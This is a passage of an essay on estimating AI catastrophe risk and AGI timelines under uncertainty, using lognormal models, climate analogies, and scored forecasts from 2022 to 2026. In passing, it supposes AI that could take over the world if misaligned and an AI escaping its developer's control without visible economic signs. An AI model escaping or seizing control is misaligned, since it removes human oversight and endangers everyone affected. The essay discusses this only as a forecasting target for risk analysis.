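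The 5 percent is the reader's fallback estimate, what they would believe about AI without the analyst's argument, rather than a penalty for uncertainty. It might come from surveys or other models, and it needs reasons like any other estimate. With a fallback of 1 percent, the total would be 0.19 percent, and with 20 percent it would be about 2.1 percent. If the fallback were below 0.1 percent, the correction would lower the estimate. Ngo described a habit of assigning the chance that "my way of thinking may be wrong" to whichever side does not carry the burden of proof. The formula deals with this habit because the reader has to put a number on that case.

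Allowing for error lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9 percent. If a reader sees a 10 percent chance that his argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk if it is, the estimate falls to 90.4 percent, and the chance of survival rises from one in a thousand to almost one in ten. The same adjustment would lower an estimate of 10 percent only to 9.5 percent. The reader has to use the same 5 percent for the sceptic and the pessimist, as long as both are talking about the same event and deadline, because that figure is the reader's own belief and does not depend on whose argument failed.

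## Does uncertainty about the date make the risk further away?

A 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 could mean that most of the danger falls in the next ten years, or that almost none of it does. To find out, planners usually start with forecasts of when AI will reach some dangerous level, because people publish far more of those than dates for a catastrophe, and then ask how dangerous that level would be. If planners learn that the forecasts' wide margins of error are even wider than they looked, the chance of arrival in the next few years might go up, go down or stay the same, and knowing only that the date is uncertain isn't enough to determine which.

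### A fixed median and a growing spread

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years must also assume a shape for the probability distribution to estimate the chance that it arrives in the next five. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. It suits this problem because a wait cannot be negative, and because people tend to misjudge long waits by a factor (half as long, three times as long) rather than by a fixed number of years.

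The spread on the log scale sets the size of those factors. With a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 12 and 33 years. With a spread of 1 that range runs from 7 to 54 years, and with 1.5 from about 4½ to 90. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

P(arrival within *t*) = Φ( ln(*t* / median) ÷ spread )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its middle. Five years is a quarter of the median, and the logarithm of a quarter is −1.39. Dividing by a spread of 0.5 puts the five-year mark 2.8 standard deviations below the middle, where only 0.3 percent of the curve remains. With a spread of 1 the mark is 1.4 standard deviations down and the chance is 8 percent. With 1.5 it is 0.9 down and the chance is 18 percent.

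The chance of waiting more than 50 years grows too, from 3 percent to 18 and then 27. Both increases come from the chance of arrival between 5 and 50 years from now, which falls from 96 percent to 55. It could easily take fifty years, as people who stress the uncertainty say, but the same uncertainty makes arrival within five years about sixty times more likely.

However uncertain the date is, the chance of arrival before the median date cannot, by definition, exceed 50 percent. If the median is 20 years away, greater uncertainty around it can make arrival in the next five years a serious possibility, but not more likely than not.

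Unlike the median, the average wait rises as the spread grows, from 23 years to 33 and then to 62, because a few very long waits pull it up. The average wait has then almost tripled, even though an arrival in the next five years has become much more likely. Someone who hears only about the average will conclude that uncertainty has made the event more distant.

### When doubt does lower the near-term chance

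If the median is 3 years instead of 20, the same widening cuts the chance of arrival within five years from 85 percent to 70 percent and then 63 percent. The five-year mark is now later than the median, so widening the distribution moves some probability beyond it. So doubt about a forecast of very early arrival is a reason to expect more time.

Some current forecasts are of this kind. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026), which estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each of the three forecasters gave a distribution, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance of arrival before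 June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after October 2070. A lognormal distribution fitted to his median and the October 2070 figure gives about a 58 percent chance of arrival by August 2031. A narrower lognormal with the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.5 gives about 78 percent.

The group's forecasts moved again within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI that would let a company dismiss all its human researchers. Their forecast moved mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. From this they calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November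 2026 had been less than 4 percent. Because the median is now so close, doubting the forecast is a reason to put the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 lower than the group does, although the recent progress was at the fast end of the range the group had forecast.

A forecaster who becomes less sure of the date might keep something other than the median fixed. Each row of the table fixes a different feature and gives the chance of arrival within five years for lognormal distributions that share it.

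| What stays the same | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 20 years | 0.3% | 8% | 18% |
| Average wait of 20 years | 0.6% | 19% | 43% |
| Single most likely wait of 20 years | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Median wait of 3 years | 85% | 70% | 63% |

If the average stays at 20 years while the late tail grows, everything else has to move earlier, so the median drops to 6½ years at the largest spread. If the most likely year stays fixed instead, the median rises to 190 years. In that row, "nobody knows when" does imply "not for a long time", but only because the forecaster has put nearly all the new probability on late dates.

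The right row depends on what the planner has learned. If the planner learns that a forecaster's past errors were larger than the forecaster admitted, by similar factors in both directions, the planner should keep the median and widen the distribution. If an engineer discovers an extra obstacle of unknown length, the planner should move the whole distribution later because of the obstacle itself. A planner who hears only "we are very uncertain" can't tell which of these has happened.

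### Not knowing the hazard rate

The yearly risk can also be uncertain. Suppose the engineers at the earth dam with no drawings agree that its hazard rate averages 5 percent a year. One thinks this is the true rate, while another thinks the embankment is equally likely to be sound, with a rate of zero, or rotten, with a rate of 10 percent. If the rate *r* acts continuously and never changes, the chance of failure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

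In the first year, the chance of failure is almost the same for both engineers, at 4.9 percent for the first and 4.8 percent for the second. Within ten years, it is 39 percent for the first and 32 percent (half of 63 percent) for the second. Over fifty years the gap is much wider, 92 percent against 50, because the second engineer's dam may last for ever.

Uncertainty lowers the figure because cumulative risk levels off. Doubling the rate from 5 to 10 percent less than doubles the ten-year chance of failure, since a dam can fail only once, so the bad case adds less risk than the good case removes. The difference grows if ten years pass without a failure. A rotten dam had only a 37 percent chance of surviving that long and a sound one was certain to, so the second engineer should now put the probability that the dam is sound at 73 percent. That engineer's expected rate has fallen to 2.7 percent,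 while the first engineer's is still 5 percent.

The argument that uncertainty makes a danger more distant is valid if the average hazard rate stays the same, but even then uncertainty barely lowers the risk in the first few years, the years planners most want to know about. If the middle estimate stays the same instead, uncertainty can bring the danger closer. For example, if the annual hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.5, 5 or 50 percent, rather than known to be 5 percent, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year rises from about 5 percent to 15 percent, and the chance within ten years rises from 39 percent to 48 percent.

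Years without a failure are also less reassuring if the failure rate can rise. If the owner of a dam raises the water every spring, ten years without failure show only that the embankment can hold the earlier, lower levels. AI is more like this dam than one whose water level stays the same. A decade in which no AI took control of anything is weak evidence about later systems if the AI of that decade could not have done so.

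### Probability on "never"

Some of a forecaster's uncertainty may be about whether the event will happen at all. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel whether, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

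Multiplying these answers by 80 percent gives an approximate overall forecast of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The forecast reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. Reporting that the experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that it will not exist this century. If 2065 passed without AGI, the same figures would imply a 50 percent chance that it would not arrive this century.

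Giving some probability to "never" lowers the probability of every date by the same proportion, so it makes early arrival less likely, but only modestly. For a forecast with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1, moving a fifth of the probability to "never" reduces the chance of arrival within five years from 8 percent to a little under 7. To reduce it to 1 percent this way alone, a forecaster would have to be 88 percent sure that the event will never happen. Uncertainty about the date isn't enough to justify such a strong opinion about what is possible.

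### The same argument about the climate

Climate scientists had a very similar dispute over a temperature instead of a date. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) wrote *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* in response to people who cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions. The uncertainty was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Several lines of evidence put it near 3°C.

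Lewandowsky and colleagues drew 10,000 values from each of several lognormal distributions, keeping the mean at 3°C and raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5°C. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06 percent to 14.5 percent. The chance of less than 2°C, a level many people regarded as safe, also rose, from 0.9 percent to 42.5 percent. They kept the mean fixed rather than the most likely value because widening a skewed distribution around its most likely value also raises the mean and median, which would have made it impossible to tell whether the extra danger came from the uncertainty or from the higher average.

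According to the paper, nearly even odds of staying below 2°C don't justify the gamble, because damage accelerates as the planet warms. If damage grows with the square of the warming, 3°C for certain causes 9 units of damage. An equal chance of 1°C and 5°C has the same average warming but causes 13 units on average, because 5°C adds more damage than 1°C avoids. The same is true of any curve that bends upwards (a convex one), a result known as Jensen's inequality. In the paper's simulation, the average damage rose from 9.3 units with the narrowest distribution to 14.8 with the widest. The effect is reversed for the second engineer's dam, because cumulative risk is a curve that bends the other way, so uncertainty about the rate lowers it.

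The sea-level part of the paper needs no assumption about damage. If the sea is likely to rise by 0.5 metres, give or take 0.36, towns have to raise their dikes by about a metre to keep the risk of flooding the same.

For AI, the counterpart of climate damage is the expected harm from an arrival at each possible date. Uncertainty about the date can raise or lower the average harm, depending on how preparation reduces it, which is less well understood than the effects of warming. Suppose every ten more years of preparation halve the harm. An arrival that is certain to come in 20 years would then do a quarter of the harm of one today, while an equal chance of arrival in 5 or 35 years would do 40 percent on average, so uncertainty makes things worse. But suppose instead that the only useful preparation takes ten years and does nothing until it is complete. An arrival that is certain to come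 in eight years would then do the full harm, and people would be better off with an equal chance of two or fourteen years, because they might finish preparing. The climate argument also started from a mean that most specialists accepted, and AI forecasters have no such mean.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also considered disagreement between experts, but this result is weaker than it may sound, because disagreement raises the overall probability only if it raises the experts' average. If their average probability of passing some temperature stays at 20 percent while their individual answers spread out, the true risk becomes more likely to be, say, 40 percent, but also more likely to be close to zero. Someone who gives every expert equal weight would still estimate a 20 percent chance.

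Lewandowsky also made the argument in blog posts, in stronger language than the paper's, writing that greater uncertainty means damage will "necessarily be greater than anticipated". On her blog Climate Etc., Judith Curry presented these posts alongside a long rebuttal by Ben Pile, a critic of environmentalism, and asked readers which was stronger. "Uncertainty has no relation to actual risk", Pile wrote, arguing that a gambler's uncertainty about how a die will land does not change how it lands. He thought that saying otherwise meant imagining that our confidence in our own thoughts affects the world. He also listed scares he considered overestimated, including the Y2K bug and several flu pandemics.

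Pile is right about the die, and about the word "necessarily". The embankment is already sound or rotten, whatever an engineer thinks. But a planner, like the two men with Knight's urn, can only use odds that fit the available information, and uncertainty does change those. Suppose a gambler wins if a six comes up at least once in ten throws. With a fair die the chance is 84 percent. Now suppose the die may have been tampered with, and there is one chance in six that it always lands on six and five chances in six that it never does. The chance of a six on the first throw is still one in six, but the chance of at least one in ten throws is now only 17 percent. A gambler who ignored the possible tampering and accepted odds based on 84 percent would lose money on average.

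Pile's principle also counts against the safe uncertainty fallacy. If ignorance cannot make warming worse, it cannot delay a dangerous AI either. His list of false alarms is a separate argument about whether people who forecast disasters tend to exaggerate, which affects where the middle of the distribution should be.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

This arithmetic doesn't determine how wide the distribution for AI should be. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", argues that it should be very wide. He thinks most people in the field should have neither "short timelines" nor "long timelines", though they usually ask one another which they have.

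Ord points out that well-informed people from different fields still disagree by decades after years of discussion, so anyone with a narrow range of dates is giving very little chance to the possibility that one of the others sees the matter more clearly. He also argues that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was known for expecting AI very soon. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this explained and concluding that such AI could be next year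 or six presidential terms away, which he considers a much better summary than "four years".

Ord himself forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. He gave the same median and interval in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July.

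The earlier half of Ord's distribution, from 3 years to a median of 12, matches a lognormal with a spread of about 1.1. That lognormal gives a 21 percent chance of arrival within five years, very close to his own figure. The later half has a larger spread. With the same 2038 median but a spread of 0.5, the five-year chance would be 4 percent. About four-fifths of his near-term risk therefore comes from the width of his distribution, so a critic who accepts his median still has good reason to question the width.

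*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions about AI, roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If arrival dates follow the same pattern on the log scale, a planner who adopts a typical expert's distribution includes only half of the total variance. For example, if the median is 20 years and the total standard deviation on the natural log scale is 1, leaving out the disagreement reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 and the chance of arrival within five years from 8 percent to 2.5 percent.

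A planner can make the same mistake by choosing a date between two experts' estimates. Suppose one expert's median is 10 years and another's is 40, each with a spread of 0.5. A compromise median of 20 years with the same spread gives a 0.3 percent chance of arrival within five years. But if either expert may be right, the planner should average their probabilities of 8 percent and almost zero, which gives about 4 percent.

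One weakness in Ord's argument from disagreement is that the people he compares are often forecasting different things. One gives a date for AI that could do 99 percent of today's remote jobs, another for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, and the prediction site Metaculus has its own definition. Ord acknowledges this and tells readers to check what each date refers to. Differences of definition are a poor reason to widen the distribution for any single event, so pooling published dates without sorting them overstates the real disagreement. Shared assumptions have the opposite effect, because they can make the spread of dates understate the uncertainty. Over one five-year period, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5, and forecasters who were realistic about how little they knew should rarely shift that much.

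A wide range of possible dates does not justify picking one date from it. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. He thinks governments should prepare for early arrival and also start work that takes many years.

### What decades of failure suggest

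The width of Ord's range comes from people's opinions about AI. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead considered what the field's record of failure alone would justify. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who was told each year only how much effort had gone into the field and whether it had produced AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked how likely that person should have thought it, after 2020, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036.

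Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional answer to questions like this. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. If each year is one attempt, then after 64 years of failure the chance of success in the following year is 1 in 66. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the 16 years to the end of 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80 percent, so AGI would have about a 20 percent chance of arriving by then.

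Davidson rejects this because the rule, applied in 1956 before any attempts had been made, gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within the first ten. He instead bases the first-year chance on how often comparable things have happened, such as a serious scientific field succeeding in building an ambitious technology. He prefers values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure.

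In his main version, someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 should give the next year a chance of 1 in (300 + *n*) after *n* years without AGI. Sixty-four such years therefore lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which makes the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 about 4 percent. The yearly chance falls so little because someone who started with those odds would have expected this outcome. The model gives an 82 percent chance of getting through the first 64 years without AGI. By contrast, in the example of the sound or rotten dam, ten years without a failure nearly halved the expected hazard rate, because a rotten dam would quite likely have failed in that time.

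Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1970, and they use far more computers. When Davidson counted growth in research effort instead of years, the central figure rose to 8 percent. When he counted growth in computing power, it rose to 15 percent. He then combined the versions, with an initial weight of 10 percent on AGI being impossible (20 percent in his most sceptical version). His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and about 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

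This distribution is extremely wide, but it puts most of its probability after 2100 or on "never", so width alone does not produce Ord's even odds by 2038. Ord and Davidson differ mainly in the evidence they use, because Davidson's person in isolation has never seen what AI systems can do. Davidson offered his figure as a starting point to adjust in the light of other evidence, and a great deal has arrived since 2020. For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had outpaced most forecasts over 18 months. Planners today shouldn't use 8 percent as an estimate, but it is useful for answering the claim that AI's long history of disappointment makes an early date absurd. Davidson found that anyone who goes much below 5 percent on this evidence must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands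 of years.

### Sceptics who want positive evidence

Many sceptics would answer that early dates deserve weight only when somebody gives a reason for them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* takes a moderate version of this position. It considers the argument that, with enough computing power, researchers could simply run a huge artificial evolution until it produced AGI. The author broadly agrees, but doesn't think this makes AGI "very likely very soon", because making such a process work would take major conceptual progress and a massive engineering effort, and early attempts would probably produce nothing interesting.

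That is a reasonable standard for "very likely". Anyone who puts most of their probability on the next two or three years is making a specific prediction and needs specific evidence for it. Lifland and colleagues accept this and show their extrapolations. A probability of a few percent doesn't need such specific evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within five years. A lognormal distribution with a median of 50 years and a spread of 1 gives almost exactly that. Someone whose estimate is far lower needs a reason for a later median, a narrower distribution or a lot of weight on "never".

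A sceptic can fairly object that the lognormal puts some probability on implausibly early dates. With a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.5, it gives a 2 percent chance of arrival within a year. If AGI needs several breakthroughs in sequence, and each takes years to turn into a working system, the true chance may be far smaller, even if the total time needed is very uncertain. Similarly, the third town's dam is safe this winter because someone has measured the rust on its gates and found that they will take eighty years to rust through.

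Davidson tried a version of this, treating AGI as a set of separate achievements, some of which had to come in order. This lowered the chance of success in the first few decades after 1956, as expected, but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because the model included no information about how many of the achievements researchers had already made by 2020. Anyone arguing from missing steps has to identify which steps are still missing and explain why they will be slow.

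Ord, who is more sceptical of early dates than many of his colleagues, gives reasons of this kind in his interview with Wiblin. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more it must master before it reaches AGI. Companies increased the computing power they used partly by spending more and diverting existing chips to AI, which they can't keep doing at the same rate. The big recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a system can try repeatedly and check its answers. An AI learning to run a café profitably in that way, he says, would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. These reasons move his median estimate into the late 2030s, but he still cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months.

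A sceptic who gives AGI a one in 10,000 chance of arriving within the next ten years is claiming far more than uncertainty about the date. In the calendar-year version of Davidson's model, a forecaster starting in 1956 would have had to give AGI about a one in 100,000 chance of arriving each year to reach that figure today. Otherwise, the sceptic needs detailed knowledge of why present methods cannot succeed, and is then no longer arguing from uncertainty.

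## How forecasts of AI progress have erred

Someone who cannot name the missing steps may still argue that very powerful AI is far away because specialists say so. That argument is only as good as the specialists' record. People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and enough of their dates have passed to show that some forecasts placed advances too early and others too late.

### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

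In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that even the inventors of a technology often think it is decades away when they are only a few years from succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran the first one in 1942.

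Wright's remark is probably genuine, since he told it at his own expense in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, although a biography that Orville authorised gives the figure as a thousand years instead of fifty. He had made the remark after a discouraging summer of glider trials. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and learned why their gliders had flown so badly, and this discovery made his forecast wrong.

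The Fermi story is weaker evidence. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single success doesn't show that Fermi was wrong. He was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when someone would produce one. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi later put atomic power fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source.

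Both examples concern technologies that arrived soon after somebody called them distant. Nobody retells the story of the engineer who said in 1960 that fusion power was fifty years away and turned out to be too optimistic. Yudkowsky's point was that a problem nobody knows how to solve feels much the same to the people working on it whether the solution is two years away or fifty. He did not claim that technologies forecast to be fifty years away usually arrive in two.

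A planner deciding how much weight to give an expert's "decades away" would need to know how often experts say it about close technologies as well as distant ones. Suppose that one technology in ten is close to success, and that experts say "decades away" about 90 percent of the distant ones and 50 percent of the close ones. Hearing them say it then lowers the chance that a technology is close from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If they said it about 90 percent of the close ones too, hearing it wouldn't change the chance at all. Wright's mistake shows that experts sometimes say it about close technologies, but no collection of such stories can show whether they do so 2 percent of the time or 90 percent.

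Even a forecaster who knows the odds exactly can look foolish afterwards. Someone who throws a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more throws on average, even just before the last throw.

### When AI researchers expected human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers to forecast AI progress since 2016, so its surveys are a better record than anecdotes. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the larger 2023 survey moved that date to 2047. The 2023 survey also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, which people who quote the 2047 date seldom mention.

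The dates also depend heavily on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers in the survey who were asked about the full automation of labour gave a median more than 69 years later than those asked about machines that could do the work. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with 44 years for "every task" and 121 for "all occupations". One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have felt they should put each one later than the last. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that respondents gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so a planner shouldn't rely on the difference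 between 2047 and, say, 2055.

Answers are easier to score when the question names a specific achievement. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to djbinder's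 *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

The researchers' median was wrong by 28 years, but the size of their mistake depends on how much probability they gave to early dates. A lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years and a spread of 1 gives only a 0.2 percent chance of success within the 21 months it took, while a spread of 1.5 gives about 3 percent. Researchers with the wider distribution would still have been surprised, but would have had some reason to prepare.

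Other forecasters did better. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Clay problems, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and a quarter less than 30. Assuming a constant hazard rate, 60 percent by 2040 implies about 6 percent by September 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) used a stricter standard, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, but they also gave a 26.5 percent chance of success before 2030.

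In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that we were "very far away" from AI contributing anything serious to these problems. He knew the problems as well as anyone, but the first solution came fifteen months later. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the advance. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

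Yudkowsky cautioned against reading too much into a surprise of this kind, because the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer can play superb chess without much general intelligence. OpenAI's agents solved one problem, but Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, so the researchers misjudged mathematics as a whole and not only the difficulty of one problem. They may not have misjudged work where an AI can't check its own answers, such as running a café.

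### Forecasts scored against results

Three forecasting exercises have now produced enough results to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 round of its standing panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who answered a public survey by the AI Digest around the start of 2025. Half of these respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

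| Forecasters | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Standing panel, experts | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
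| Standing panel, experts | Score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |
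| AI Digest survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | Share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Todd has made the broadest comparison, covering 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks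 that take a skilled person three hours, but it did so in April.

Todd, a member of the panel, includes his own mistakes. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, but AI was nearly there in September 2026. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Clay problems by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to indecision in early 2025, when progress had recently sped up and nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. He says that early in a benchmark, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a system scoring 4 percent may be much closer to a high score than it seems.

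This is good evidence that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve in 2025 and 2026. It is weaker evidence than a dozen separate mistakes would be, because a single change, the faster trend that began in 2024, caused most of the errors, including those about revenue.

Scoring long-range forecasts early also makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. If experts predict that AI will score 75 percent on a test by 2030, critics can call the forecast too slow as soon as AI passes 75 percent, but they can't call it too fast until 2030. An early count will therefore miss many of the forecasts that overestimate progress. Questions with a fixed date in the near future don't have this problem, and on those the 421 AI Digest forecasters sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it.

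Small tests can also exaggerate surprises. The hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro contained 15 problems. Before the top score jumped from 7 to 33 percent, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The new model solved five, which is a large improvement for one model but a smaller advance for the field than the scores suggest.

### Forecasts that were too fast

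AI's founders made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, expected significant advances from one summer's work by a well-chosen group. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

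Later experts were wrong about particular jobs. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring them. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Other companies eventually put driverless taxis on the streets, but General Motors gave up on its robotaxi business, Cruise, in 2024. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide only 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030.

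AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and grades four as misses, including Hinton's. The other misses are Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success is the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one in five is no better a guide to forecasts in general than the stories of Wright and Fermi are.

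Radiology and driving, unlike olympiad problems, involve much that is hard to test. An AI that reads most scans correctly still has to deal with rare conditions, hospital procedures, the law and patients. Benchmarks measure the part of a job that is easiest to test, and Hinton seems to have treated that part as the whole job. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in older Metaculus forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

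Most recent forecasters did not repeat Hinton's mistake when predicting AI's effect on the whole economy. They expected little change in GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. So predicting "not yet" has worked better for the economy than for mathematics, where it was a bad forecast over the same years. Which record matters for a catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Mass unemployment requires millions of employers to change how they work. To escape its developer's control, an AI would need only the ability and the opportunity, and it could have both while national statistics looked normal.

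The 2022 tournament is also evidence against a general rule that technology arrives sooner than experts think, because its participants were far too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend formula.

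### A forecasting group that moved its dates both ways

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough to show how one group handled its errors. In April 2025, its scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group considered this the single most likely course of events, but it was not their median forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for when AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything was 2028. By the end of 2025, he had moved it to about 2030.

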